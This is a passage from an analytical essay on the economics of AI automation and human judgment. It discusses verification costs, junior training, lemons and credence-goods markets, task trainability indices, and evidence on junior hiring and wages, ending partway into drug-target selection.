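*M* + *P* − *d* × *S*,

where *M* is the share of working time that people spend on execution, *P* is the share they spend on simulated practice, and *d* is the fraction of experience they lose each year. Experience settles where gains and losses balance, at (*M* + *P*) / *d*.

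If people spend half their time on execution, do no simulated practice and lose 5% of their experience a year, experience settles at 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. If AI then reduces execution to a tenth of their time, experience eventually falls to 2, and checking the reminders costs $600 instead of $120. The decline is slow, and experience would still be about 6.9 after ten years.

In this equation, people learn nothing from checking, so a junior doctor who reviews AI diagnoses all day would gain no experience. That is hard to believe. Catalini and colleagues don't seem to believe it either, since they advise firms to train juniors by rotating them through supervised verification work.

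The prediction also requires wages to stay fixed while experience falls. If wages rise faster than experience, as they do for the better expert, the formula gives the opposite result, that a loss of experience makes checking cheaper. The two results are compatible only if *S* means one expert's experience in one case and everyone's in the other, but Catalini and colleagues use the same symbol for both.

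*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss of junior training isn't inevitable. In its model, the same technology does entry-level tasks and helps managers create new ones. If people can learn enough on the job, the economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms leave many tasks to workers, who learn quickly and become skilled managers. Cheaper technology then helps these managers create more tasks for workers to learn from. In the other, firms automate most entry-level work, and cheaper technology pushes learning toward zero.

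No single firm has a good reason to prevent the bad outcome, because workers can take what they learn to another employer. Afrouzi and colleagues advise against a general tax on the technology, which would also discourage firms from creating new tasks. They propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidizing the creation and upkeep of new tasks at the same rate. Their results come from theory and numerical examples, so they don't show which state the economy will reach.

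### Experts who train their replacements

The second erosion is the "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI's work, the correction becomes training data, which adds to the stock of knowledge, *K*, and makes the task cheaper to automate.

Suppose AI can do a task for $200 when the stock of knowledge is 100, while a person does it for $150. A hundred experts together add 10 to the stock each year by correcting the AI's attempts. After three years and four months the stock reaches 133, the AI's cost falls below $150, and the experts lose the work. An expert who foresees this and refuses to take part delays it by only about 12 days, but gives up more than three years of pay for corrections. Each expert therefore acts rationally by helping to automate the job, even though all of them would rather keep it.

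*No Last Mile* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that evaluating and auditing AI's work and handling exceptions will be a lasting need, not a temporary bridge to full automation, because AI systems in use need continual updates. The disagreement is partly about whether knowledge goes out of date. Catalini and colleagues' equation assumes that it never does. If a tenth of the stock of knowledge became obsolete each year, the experts' corrections would only just replace the loss, so the AI's cost would stay at $200 and the experts would keep both jobs.

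How widely a correction helps also matters. Catalini and colleagues treat all knowledge as one stock that makes every task cheaper to automate, whereas *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) considers each task's data separately. It assumes that people do better than AI at tasks with little data and worse at tasks with a lot. If so, a specialist in rare diseases is safer from automation than a radiologist who reads thousands of similar scans, because AI has fewer of the specialist's cases to learn from.

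### What the model assumes and what it proves

The conclusion that income will move from execution to verification is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count verification as "non-measurable" work only while nobody can reduce it to a measurement. Once a program can do the checking, they reclassify it as execution. For example, looking for double-booked appointments is verification when the physician does it by eye but becomes execution when software does it. Under these definitions, no example of AI taking over a check could count against the claim that checking remains human. We can still measure how much checking is left for people and what it pays.

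The rest depends on how the model combines the two kinds of work:

effective labor = *N*^(1 − *a*) × *M*^*a*

Here *N* is non-measurable capacity, or experts' hours multiplied by their experience. *M* is now measurable capacity, or people's execution plus the AI work that passes the verifiability test, and *a* is a fixed number. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Its elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, so cheaper execution leaves judgment's share of the cost unchanged.

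In the $100 job with $80 of execution and $20 of judgment, *a* is 0.8. If AI adds 99 times as much verified execution as people do, $20 of every $100 spent still goes to judgment. People who execute get one hundredth of the remaining $80, or 80 cents, and the owners of the AI get $79.20. In the model, then, income moves from workers who execute to the owners of the AI, and the share paid for judgment stays the same.

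The pay for an hour of judgment can still rise a great deal. A hundred times as much execution raises effective labor about 40-fold, and a fifth of the larger total still goes to judgment. But this is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that verification is the "ultimate weak link" that holds back growth however much AI can do. That claim requires an elasticity below 1, because at exactly 1, more execution raises output without limit even if the number of experts never grows.

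The fixed shares are also hard to reconcile with the reclassification. If 19 of 20 kinds of judgment became measurable, the share of measurable work should rise. But *a* stays constant in the model, so the one remaining kind of judgment would earn the whole 20%.

More seriously, the equations don't limit how much work an expert can check. If checking one example of a task is affordable, all AI work of that kind counts as verified, whether there are ten plans or ten million. Catalini and colleagues say that firms will have to ration checks and take samples. A shortage of experts could enter the equations through a higher wage, but their core model takes wages as given.

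That also means the core model can't show where pay will go. It proves that AI becomes cheap at every task as computing power grows, that experience falls when people do less execution, and that AI systems drift from human intentions without enough oversight. Each result follows fairly directly from its assumptions. The claims about pay come later in the paper, which sketches the intuition and leaves the full formal treatment to an updated version.

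Nobody has fitted the model's numbers to data, and its graphs use illustrative values. Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that firms hire fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the missing junior loop, but they don't use it to estimate how fast experience declines or how much the cost of checking will rise.

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 447*, thought the paper was full of fun ideas but suspected that AI had written parts of it, and said the economic theory seemed included "for the performance of theory". In the acknowledgements, the human authors thank four AI models for "scalable execution" and credit themselves with intent and verification. The contradictions in the paper's equations matter more than who wrote them. The two cost curves are still useful for thinking about which work firms will check, but they don't predict pay.

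The model also leaves out the work of specifying what people want. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI is safe to use even when nobody can write a full specification, as long as someone can verify the result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell you what the correct answer is. If a fifth of a project's steps are new to the AI, a person has to supply what is missing in each of them, and doubling the project's length doubles this work. Perfect automatic checking would eliminate human review, but people would still have to specify what they want.

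### When the employer can't measure the work

In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a presentation at a California town hall on the future of work, Wu (2026) says value will remain in tasks that nobody can measure. Her co-author Catalini doesn't think this protects most experts, because AI keeps making more kinds of work measurable. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he calls it "mostly cope" when people say AI won't replace them because of their taste or judgment. He makes exceptions for frontier research, for politics and other work that depends on social agreement, and for deciding what is worth caring about.

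Work doesn't necessarily pay well even while it stays hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Most jobs include several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a physician works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between seeing patients, which the clinic can count, and thinking about difficult cases, which it can't. The value to the clinic is the product of the hours she spends on each. On a fixed wage, she is willing to spend 20 hours on each, as the clinic asks, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If the clinic offers even a small bonus per patient, each hour of thinking costs her money, so she spends all 40 hours seeing patients. The value then falls to 40 × 0 = 0,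 so the clinic does best to pay no bonus.

This explains how she is paid better than how much. If AI took over the countable work, the conflict between the tasks would disappear, but the clinic would lose its only measure of what she does. It could pay her based on results that appear three years later. Those results depend partly on luck, so she would want higher average pay. The extra pay would compensate her for the risk rather than reward better judgment.

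### When buyers can't tell good work from bad

If buyers can't judge the quality of work, people who do good work may be unable to earn a living from it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, where sellers know which ones are "lemons" and buyers don't.

Suppose consultants sell AI-written reports. A careful consultant spends $80 producing and checking each report, which is worth $100 to a client. A careless one spends $5 on a report worth $20. Clients can't tell the two kinds of report apart. If half the consultants are careful, the average report is worth $60, so clients won't pay more than that. Careful consultants would lose at least $20 on each report, so they leave the market. Clients then realize that only careless reports remain and pay at most $20.

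The careful consultants can stay in the market only if they write at least three-quarters of the reports, because the average report is then worth $80 or more. AI makes this harder by letting careless sellers produce far more reports at almost no cost. Catalini and colleagues expect the same problem for AI work in general, with cheap, unaudited output crowding out good work.

Careful sellers can save the market by offering a warranty. Suppose 1% of careful reports fail and 40% of careless ones do, and a consultant promises to pay $300 for each failure. The warranty costs a careful consultant $3 per report on average and a careless one $120. If a careful report costs $80 to produce and a careless one costs $5, then at a price of $100 the careful consultant makes $17 per report, while the careless one loses $25 and has no reason to offer the warranty.

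Such guarantees already exist for AI. In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI agent, after simulated attacks gave insurers a basis for pricing the risk. Anyone who gives such a guarantee needs the expertise to avoid claims and the money to pay them. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to insure the work. How the experts and the firms' owners split the income depends on which of them is harder to replace.

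The demand for careful checking also depends on who pays for failures. A $3,000 check that would prevent $10,000 of expected damage is worth buying. But a firm that bears only a fifth of the damage would save just $2,000, so it skips the check and the expert isn't paid. In that case, stricter liability would raise the expert's pay more than better judgment would.

### When buyers never find out

A warranty is useful only if the client eventually notices that the work was bad. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" for services whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Many medical treatments and repairs are credence goods, as is much professional advice.

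Suppose a consultant persuades a clinic to buy a $50,000 reorganization, and fewer patients miss their visits. The clinic never learns whether a $5,000 change would have worked just as well. The consultant earns more because the advice is hard to check, but the extra $45,000 may have bought nothing. Clients who suspect this may refuse to hire a consultant even when they need one. One remedy is to have the consultant earn the same profit on both services, which removes the reason to recommend the expensive one. For this to work, the client must be able to see which service was delivered.

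Clients can also get advice from AI. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) cites consumer reports that 62% to 74% of younger American adults use generative AI to help manage their finances. A cheap second opinion could make it harder for a consultant to sell an unnecessary reorganization. But clients who can't judge a consultant's advice can't judge the AI's either, so fees could fall without clients getting any better at recognizing good advice.

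### When the employer doesn't know what workers prefer

Employers may lack information about their workers as well as about the work. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) studies a firm that divides two types of task between a machine and workers. The firm knows how productive its workers are but not how burdensome each worker finds each task. To find out, it lets workers choose from a menu of workloads, such as many records and few phone calls, or the reverse, designed so that nobody gains by misstating their preferences.

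If the firm already knows nearly everything about its workers' preferences, automating some of the records frees people to make calls. Calls become cheaper to get done, and workers generate less surplus for the firm. If preferences vary widely and the firm knows little about them, automation can have the opposite effect. The menu worked partly because workers revealed their preferences when they chose between records and calls. With fewer records to offer, getting the calls done can cost the firm more, and the surplus that workers generate can rise.

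In Valenzuela-Stookey's model, the hidden information is about what workers like, not the quality of their work. The surplus is also different from wages, which are fixed in the basic version of the model. The model therefore doesn't show that automation raises pay whenever work is hard to check. Its main results also hold when several firms compete for workers. Hidden preferences can reverse the effect of automation on what workers are worth to a firm, but nobody has shown that hidden quality does the same.

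### How hard is too hard

Work that is hard to check earns a premium when the expert can tell good work from bad, the client can't, and the expert can prove her reliability with a track record, a license or a warranty. Without that proof, clients pay her what they would pay a careless rival. If she can't judge the work either, she can't offer to check it for them. The premium also requires a client who loses something when the work fails, and it shrinks as more people learn to do the checking.

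The cost-to-verify formula roughly estimates where the premium ends. If the physician's wage is $1,200 a day, her experience is 10 and the clinic's budget is $5,000, the clinic pays more for a check as the feedback delay grows, up to about 42 working days. With a longer delay, the check costs more than the budget, so she earns nothing from it. A new law that made the clinic pay for more of the damage could raise its budget above $90,000 and get the plan for the second site checked.

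Better measurement could do the same. If early data on patient demand showed within 30 working days whether the second site would succeed, the check would cost $3,600, and the clinic would start paying her to do it. A program might later use the same data to do the check without her, so easier checking can create work for experts before eliminating it.

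## How much working time and pay lies in checkable tasks

Most people at work don't choose problems or decide what counts as success. At a clinic, a receptionist books visits, a billing clerk sends claims to insurers, and a cleaner mops the waiting room. Somebody else has already set the standard for each task, and a supervisor can usually tell in a few minutes whether the result meets it. Even the physician spends part of her day on records and forms that a colleague could check for errors. The argument that most labor is checkable starts from examples like these. Its proponents can accept that judgment matters, but they have to show that it takes up few hours and that many jobs that seem from outside to be judgment consist largely of small steps with right and wrong answers.

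Adding up the checkable steps in a job can overstate how much of the job an outsider could check, because the whole job can be harder to check than its steps. For example, a report can contain no errors and still answer the wrong question. But researchers can at least count the steps.

### An index of what AI can learn

Tomei and Klein Teeselink used a language model to score 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations for how easily AI could learn them. The tasks come from O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Their RL Feasibility Index is named after reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error training that works best when rewards can be verified.

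The language model first classifies each task by whether it needs a human body. It labels 43.9% of the tasks as physical, and these score zero because the index covers only training that happens in software. The model then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
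| Simulability | A computer can imitate the work setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | The relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | One case looks much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes few decisions in a row | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance come quickly and in detail | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
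| Output | The work leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

To get the task's score, Tomei and Klein Teeselink average the eight ratings and rescale the result to run from 0 to 100:

score = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

An average rating of 5.5 gives a score of 50. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. The model's rating also depends on who does the task. Preparing reports scores high for a statistical assistant, who mostly formats tables, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh the views of many people.

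Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed closely by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Computer and mathematical occupations average 56, office and administrative support 53, and construction 8.

To see how the scores relate to pay and seniority, Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched them to 94.5 million American jobs in a database of online professional profiles.

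| | Low end | Peak | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wage | 34.2 (lowest-paid tenth) | 42.7 (eighth tenth) | 39.0 (best-paid tenth) |
| By seniority | 37.0 (entry level) | 42.9 (mid-level) | 34.2 (executives) |

Executives score lowest, which fits the view that judgment is hard to automate, but the differences between seniority levels are small compared with the spread between occupations (a standard deviation of 18.5 points). Every job also gets the average score of its occupation, so a junior accountant and a senior one score the same. The seniority pattern therefore reflects which occupations senior people work in. The argument about judgment depends on whether senior people do less trainable work than junior colleagues in the same occupation, which these scores can't show.

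Pay has no clear link with the index once seniority is taken out of the comparison. Doubling the average salary goes with a score about 1.7 points lower across all occupations and about 1.8 points higher within broad occupational groups, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Low-paid manual jobs such as cleaning score zero for trainability, which could mask a tendency for better-paid office jobs to be less trainable. There is a hint of this among occupations where language models could speed up a lot of the work. In October 2022, jobs in the less trainable of these occupations paid $122,970 on average, compared with $99,348 in the more trainable ones. However, chief executives hold almost half of the jobs in the less trainable group, and many of its other occupations are in science and medicine, where the physical gate accounts for part of the low score.

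### Why trainable doesn't mean checkable

The index scores dishwashers at zero because software can't hold a plate, even though anyone can see at once whether a dish is clean. Mental health counselors and family therapists score a little above the median occupation, although the scoring instructions give the outcomes of psychotherapy as an example of contested professional judgment. They work by talking and writing, so most of their tasks pass the physical gate, where half of all occupations lose many of theirs.

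The equal weights widen the gap. A task with the lowest possible rating for verification and full marks on the other seven dimensions would score 87.5, well above data entry. Such a task may not exist, because most of the ratings rise and fall together, but verification accounts for at most 12.5 points of the total.

The verification rating alone is more relevant to the dispute. Among tasks that pass the gate, at least a quarter score 7 or higher and at least a quarter score 3 or lower. If a 7 counts as checkable, checkable digital tasks make up at least 14% of all tasks. If every physical task were checkable too, which is surely too generous, the figure would be at least 58%. The checkable share therefore depends mostly on how much physical work is checkable. The index doesn't rate physical tasks for checkability, and people arguing about AI and judgment rarely discuss them.

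Even the verification ratings favor the optimists' view. The language model is instructed to consider methods that could plausibly exist within five years, including AI judges. Some tasks therefore count as checkable on the assumption that judgment will become checkable, which is the point in dispute.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with two other language models and got nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, though all three could share the same errors. Nobody has yet tested whether the index predicts which tasks firms automate. A firm also has to recover the cost of building the training environment, so it may never automate a rare or badly paid task, even one with a high score.

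### Tacit knowledge and wages

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used three language models to score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on how much tacit knowledge they require. Tacit knowledge is what people learn from experience and find hard to put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse. Schaal finds that better-paid occupations need more of it. The models also scored how much trained workers differ in performance, how much digital data exists about the task, and how large an advantage the human brain has.

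Schaal shows the link between tacit knowledge and wages in a chart but doesn't estimate its strength, and the instructions to the language model partly build the link in. They define tasks high in tacit knowledge as those "predominantly performed by senior professionals with years of experience". Senior professionals earn more, so a model that followed the instructions would have produced the link even if tacit knowledge had no effect on pay.

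Work that is easy to check can also depend on tacit knowledge. A baker may be unable to explain how good dough feels, but any customer can judge the bread by tasting it. So if wages rise with tacit knowledge, that would show that experience raises pay, but not that producing hard-to-check results does.

The two indices also disagree about managers. Management is the most exposed category in Schaal's overall index, while chief executives score below the median on the RL Feasibility Index. Schaal treats large differences between trained workers as a sign that evolution hasn't perfected a skill and that machines could overtake people at it. Tomei and Klein Teeselink look for fast, clear feedback, which executives seldom get. Neither index can show how safe managerial judgment is from automation until one theory proves better at predicting automation.

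### From tasks to hours

Both indices count tasks, but tasks vary widely in how long they take. Tomei and Klein Teeselink give important tasks more weight, but this makes almost no difference to an occupation's score. If examining patients is one of 20 tasks in a physician's job description, it gets roughly a twentieth of the weight even if it takes half her week.

Surveys measure working time directly. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar and colleagues asked 484 software developers at Microsoft how they divide their week. The developers spent about a tenth of it writing code and about as much on meetings and other communication. This is compatible with Narayanan's estimate that execution is a third of software work, since execution also includes debugging and testing. But the survey sorts time by activity, and most activities mix checkable work with work that is hard to check. An hour of coding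 can include a decision about what the customer needs, and a meeting can be about whether a test passed.

Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week at $80 an hour and spends half that time on checkable tasks. One way to estimate what the other 20 hours are worth is to take the developer's weekly pay of $3,200 and subtract what it would cost to have someone else do the checkable tasks.

| Who does the checkable 20 hours | Cost | Left for the other 20 hours | Per hour | Share of pay |
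|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer at $80 an hour | $1,600 | $1,600 | $80 | 50% |
| A junior at $50 an hour | $1,000 | $2,200 | $110 | 69% |
| AI, for $100 in all | $100 | $3,100 | $155 | 97% |

Judgment is worth between 50% and 97% of the developer's pay, depending on the price of the alternative, which is the only thing that differs between rows. The last row also assumes that the employer would keep paying $3,200. An employer who needs only the other 20 hours could offer a half-time contract at $80 an hour, which would leave the developer with $1,600. The developer's pay would end up between those two figures, depending on how many other people could do the remaining work and how much more of it the employer wants.

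### The price of a choice

Researchers sometimes use market prices instead, but they can easily attach a price to the wrong thing. SWE-Lancer, a test that Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built in 2025, uses 1,488 freelance software tasks with real prices totaling $1 million. In 764 of them, the AI has to write code that passes tests. In the other 724, which the researchers call management tasks, it has to pick the best of several freelancers' proposals for a job, and its answer is correct if it matches the real manager's choice.

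The management tasks account for $585,225 of the $1 million, but each is priced at what the client paid for the whole job, including the coding. Their 59% share therefore doesn't measure how much of the market value of software work lies in judgment. If a manager on $90 an hour takes 20 minutes to choose among proposals for a $1,000 repair, the choice costs $30. An AI that makes the same choice gets credit for $1,000 on the benchmark.

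This is far off, because if every management task had four proposals, an AI that picked at random would be right a quarter of the time and would "earn" about $146,000 without reading any of them. The $30 is too low, because it is the cost of the manager's time and not the value of a good choice. If the best proposal saves the client $5,000 in later repairs compared with the average one, choosing it is worth more than the whole $1,000 job. To measure that saving, someone would have to carry out the rejected proposals too.

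### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is greatly lowering the cost of checkable work, it should affect who gets hired and what they earn. Junior staff are the natural group to examine, because firms often give them well-defined tasks and leave open-ended decisions to senior staff.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million American workers using payroll records from ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by how much a language model could speed up the work. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced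 workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations, not from layoffs. Young workers in these occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, as have other workers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI may be automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners.

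Their main measure doesn't test that explanation, because it captures exposure to language models rather than checkability. The two differ a great deal among digital tasks, where Tomei and Klein Teeselink find a correlation of only 0.38 between their index and exposure. An editor's work, for instance, is highly exposed but hard to train models on.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use the AI model Claude to separate occupations where it mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10 percentage points more in occupations where the share of use in which Claude does the task was one standard deviation higher. The same difference had almost no effect on workers over 40, who did slightly better where AI mostly helps. Entry-level employment also grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified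 knowledge, meaning knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but this link is no longer statistically significant once the comparison allows for how many workers have degrees. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that link remains significant after the same adjustment.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms instead of occupations. They searched nearly 200 million job advertisements for firms recruiting someone to build generative AI into their work, and found 10,433 among about 281,000 firms. Starting in early 2023, junior employment at these adopters fell relative to other firms and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment kept rising as it had before. The result holds when they compare juniors with seniors in the same firm at the same time, so a shock that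 affected everyone at the firm equally can't explain it.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked at which tasks the advertisements mention. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less common in junior advertisements, by about 15 to 17 percentage points more than the least exposed tasks. Senior advertisements show no such change. This is the most direct evidence that junior jobs are losing execution tasks, but it comes from fewer than a thousand firms and is only marginally significant for juniors alone. The study found little sign that juniors were taking over senior tasks in exchange, so they seem to have lost some execution work without gaining much work that requires judgment.

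Junior hiring began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganized their work around it, so automation alone doesn't easily explain the timing. Hosseini and Lichtinger think managers may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, the early decline reflects what managers believed about AI, and it could reverse if they were wrong.

### Remote work and other explanations

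*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that much of this evidence does not separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do remotely, and the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77. Remote work gives firms a separate reason to avoid hiring beginners, who are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly away from colleagues.

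Lambert and Schindler analyse 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they consider AI exposure alone, an occupation that is two standard deviations more exposed has a junior share of new hires about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. They find much the same gap when they consider remote work alone. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, but that of AI shrinks sharply and is often no longer statistically significant.

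Firms may be avoiding juniors because remote work has made their effort and progress harder to observe, or because their tasks are easy to check and so easier to hand to AI. Both explanations predict fewer junior hires in the same office occupations, so the hiring figures alone can't distinguish them.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. They also see the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, where bank tellers and receptionists are among the more exposed. For now, that is a good reason to think that remote work isn't the whole explanation. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and advertisements and classify juniors differently.

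Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Employment of young workers differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees cuts this gap to 9 points and leaves it only weakly significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may replace what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

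The pandemic explains some of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, which was gone by the time ChatGPT appeared, but the remaining 17 points must have another explanation.

The payroll data may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in a large national survey, too small a gap to distinguish from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same three economists add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

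Official employment records give some support to the larger figure. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. But Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours after two years. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring in the United States, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share.

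### Has pay moved toward judgment?

Fewer junior jobs wouldn't show that judgment has become more valuable. If it had, experienced people in exposed occupations should be getting larger raises than experienced people elsewhere.

The payroll data show little sign of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base pay has changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. Among people who stayed with their employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Among older new hires, starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs, which is consistent with the argument for judgment, but the difference is small. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs, so the data may miss some of the reward for judgment. Wages also tend to adjust slowly.

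In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) find larger changes, most of which count against the argument. They compare occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th, within office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. Relative to the less exposed occupations, median wages in the more exposed ones had fallen by 4.9% by 2025, according to an official survey. By 2026, advertised wages had fallen by 8.7% and starting wages by 10.8%.

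Starting wages fell in relative terms by about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no significant change for senior positions. If juniors would otherwise have earned $60,000 and seniors $120,000, a 7.5% loss brings juniors down to $55,500, and seniors now earn 2.16 times as much as juniors instead of twice as much. The ratio rises although seniors' pay hasn't, so a higher ratio alone doesn't show that the market has started to reward judgment.

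The data company Revelio partly estimates the starting wages, using advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey. That might explain why the payroll records, which contain actual base pay, show no such decline for young new hires. But the advertised wages are direct observations and fell almost as much, and the official survey also suggests a decline. The decline remains after Azar and his co-authors adjust for remote work and for shocks to particular industries or firms.

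The fall in pay may have less to do with which tasks AI took over than with workers' bargaining position. Azar and colleagues find that moves directly from one job to another fell by 2.8 percentage points in the more exposed occupations, or 29% of their earlier level, while long spells out of work did not increase. Workers in those occupations also became less likely to leave in response to low pay. An employer can pay staff less when they have few other offers, even if their work is as valuable as before. This could hold down a senior employee's pay however good their judgment is.

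Klein Teeselink and Carey used hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries to test Autor and Thompson's prediction that whether pay rises or falls depends on which part of a job AI takes over. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI can automate many tasks. Wages rise where AI takes over the routine tasks and fall where it takes over the specialized ones. A human resources specialist who no longer does the paperwork, which is checkable, can concentrate on difficult disputes between employees, which fewer people can handle. Junior software engineers also lose a checkable task, writing code, but they don't benefit because it was the part of their job that took years to learn.

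## What choosing the right problem is worth in drug research and software

Pay is a poor guide to the value of judgment, so this section looks at results. Drug companies and large websites record which projects they chose and how those projects turned out. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much the choice of project mattered, partly separating this from how well people carried out the work.

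### Cheap screening and expensive drugs

A new drug usually starts with a target, typically a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Researchers screen many compounds for ones that act on the target, test the best in cells and animals, and then try them in people. Much of this work is execution, which has become far cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that screening has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

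Scannell and Bosley's explanation starts from the fact that a screening test is only a stand-in for what happens in patients. A test's predictive validity is the correlation, ρ (rho), between how compounds perform on the test and in patients. At 0 the test is useless, and at 1 it ranks compounds perfectly.

In a simplified version of their model, a company screens some compounds and develops the one with the best test score. Test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and we measure both in standard deviations above the average compound. Then, on average,

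quality of the chosen compound = ρ × its test score.

The best of 1,000 compounds scores about 3.24 on average, the best of 10,000 about 3.85, and the best of 100,000 about 4.38. Multiplying by ρ gives the quality the company can expect:

| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 screened | 10,000 screened | 100,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
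| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

A company with a correlation of 0.5 gains about as much from raising it to 0.6 as from screening ten times as many compounds. If the correlation starts at 0.3, raising it to 0.4 gains about as much as screening a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley measure the gain differently, by the share of selected compounds that would succeed in patients. Over much of the range they examine, raising the correlation by 0.1 increases that share more than screening ten times as many compounds does. The main exception is a search for very rare successes with a test that is already good, where screening more compounds helps a lot.

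In this model, the test's validity and the number of compounds screened are complements, as judgment and execution were in the clinic. Raising the test's correlation by 0.1 adds 0.32 to the expected quality with 1,000 compounds and 0.44 with 100,000. Cheaper execution therefore makes a better test more valuable, but a hundredfold increase in screening raises the value of that improvement by only about a third.

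Adding more tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all compounds are good enough and each test passes the top tenth. A company with one test that has a 0.9 correlation with results in patients screens 14 compounds for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. A second test can make the selection worse if it largely duplicates the first and predicts results in patients poorly.

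The model shows that a small fall in validity could have cancelled out enormous savings in the laboratory, but it is only a hypothesis that this happened. Scannell and Bosley suspect that researchers cured the diseases with good tests first, which left them with the diseases that had bad ones. They also think managers favored what they could count, such as the number of compounds screened, over a new test's validity, which is "an educated guess at best". To measure validity properly, a company would have to give patients many compounds, including those that failed the test.

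Strictly speaking, picking a test is part of specifying success. But some diseases have much better tests than others, so the choice of disease largely determines how good the test can be.

### Targets with genetic support

The choice of target is better documented. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes the corresponding protein more or less active. If they get a disease more or less often than other people, that is evidence that a drug acting on the protein could affect the disease. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 target-disease pairs from a commercial database of drug projects against published genetic findings and found this kind of evidence for 7.3% of them.

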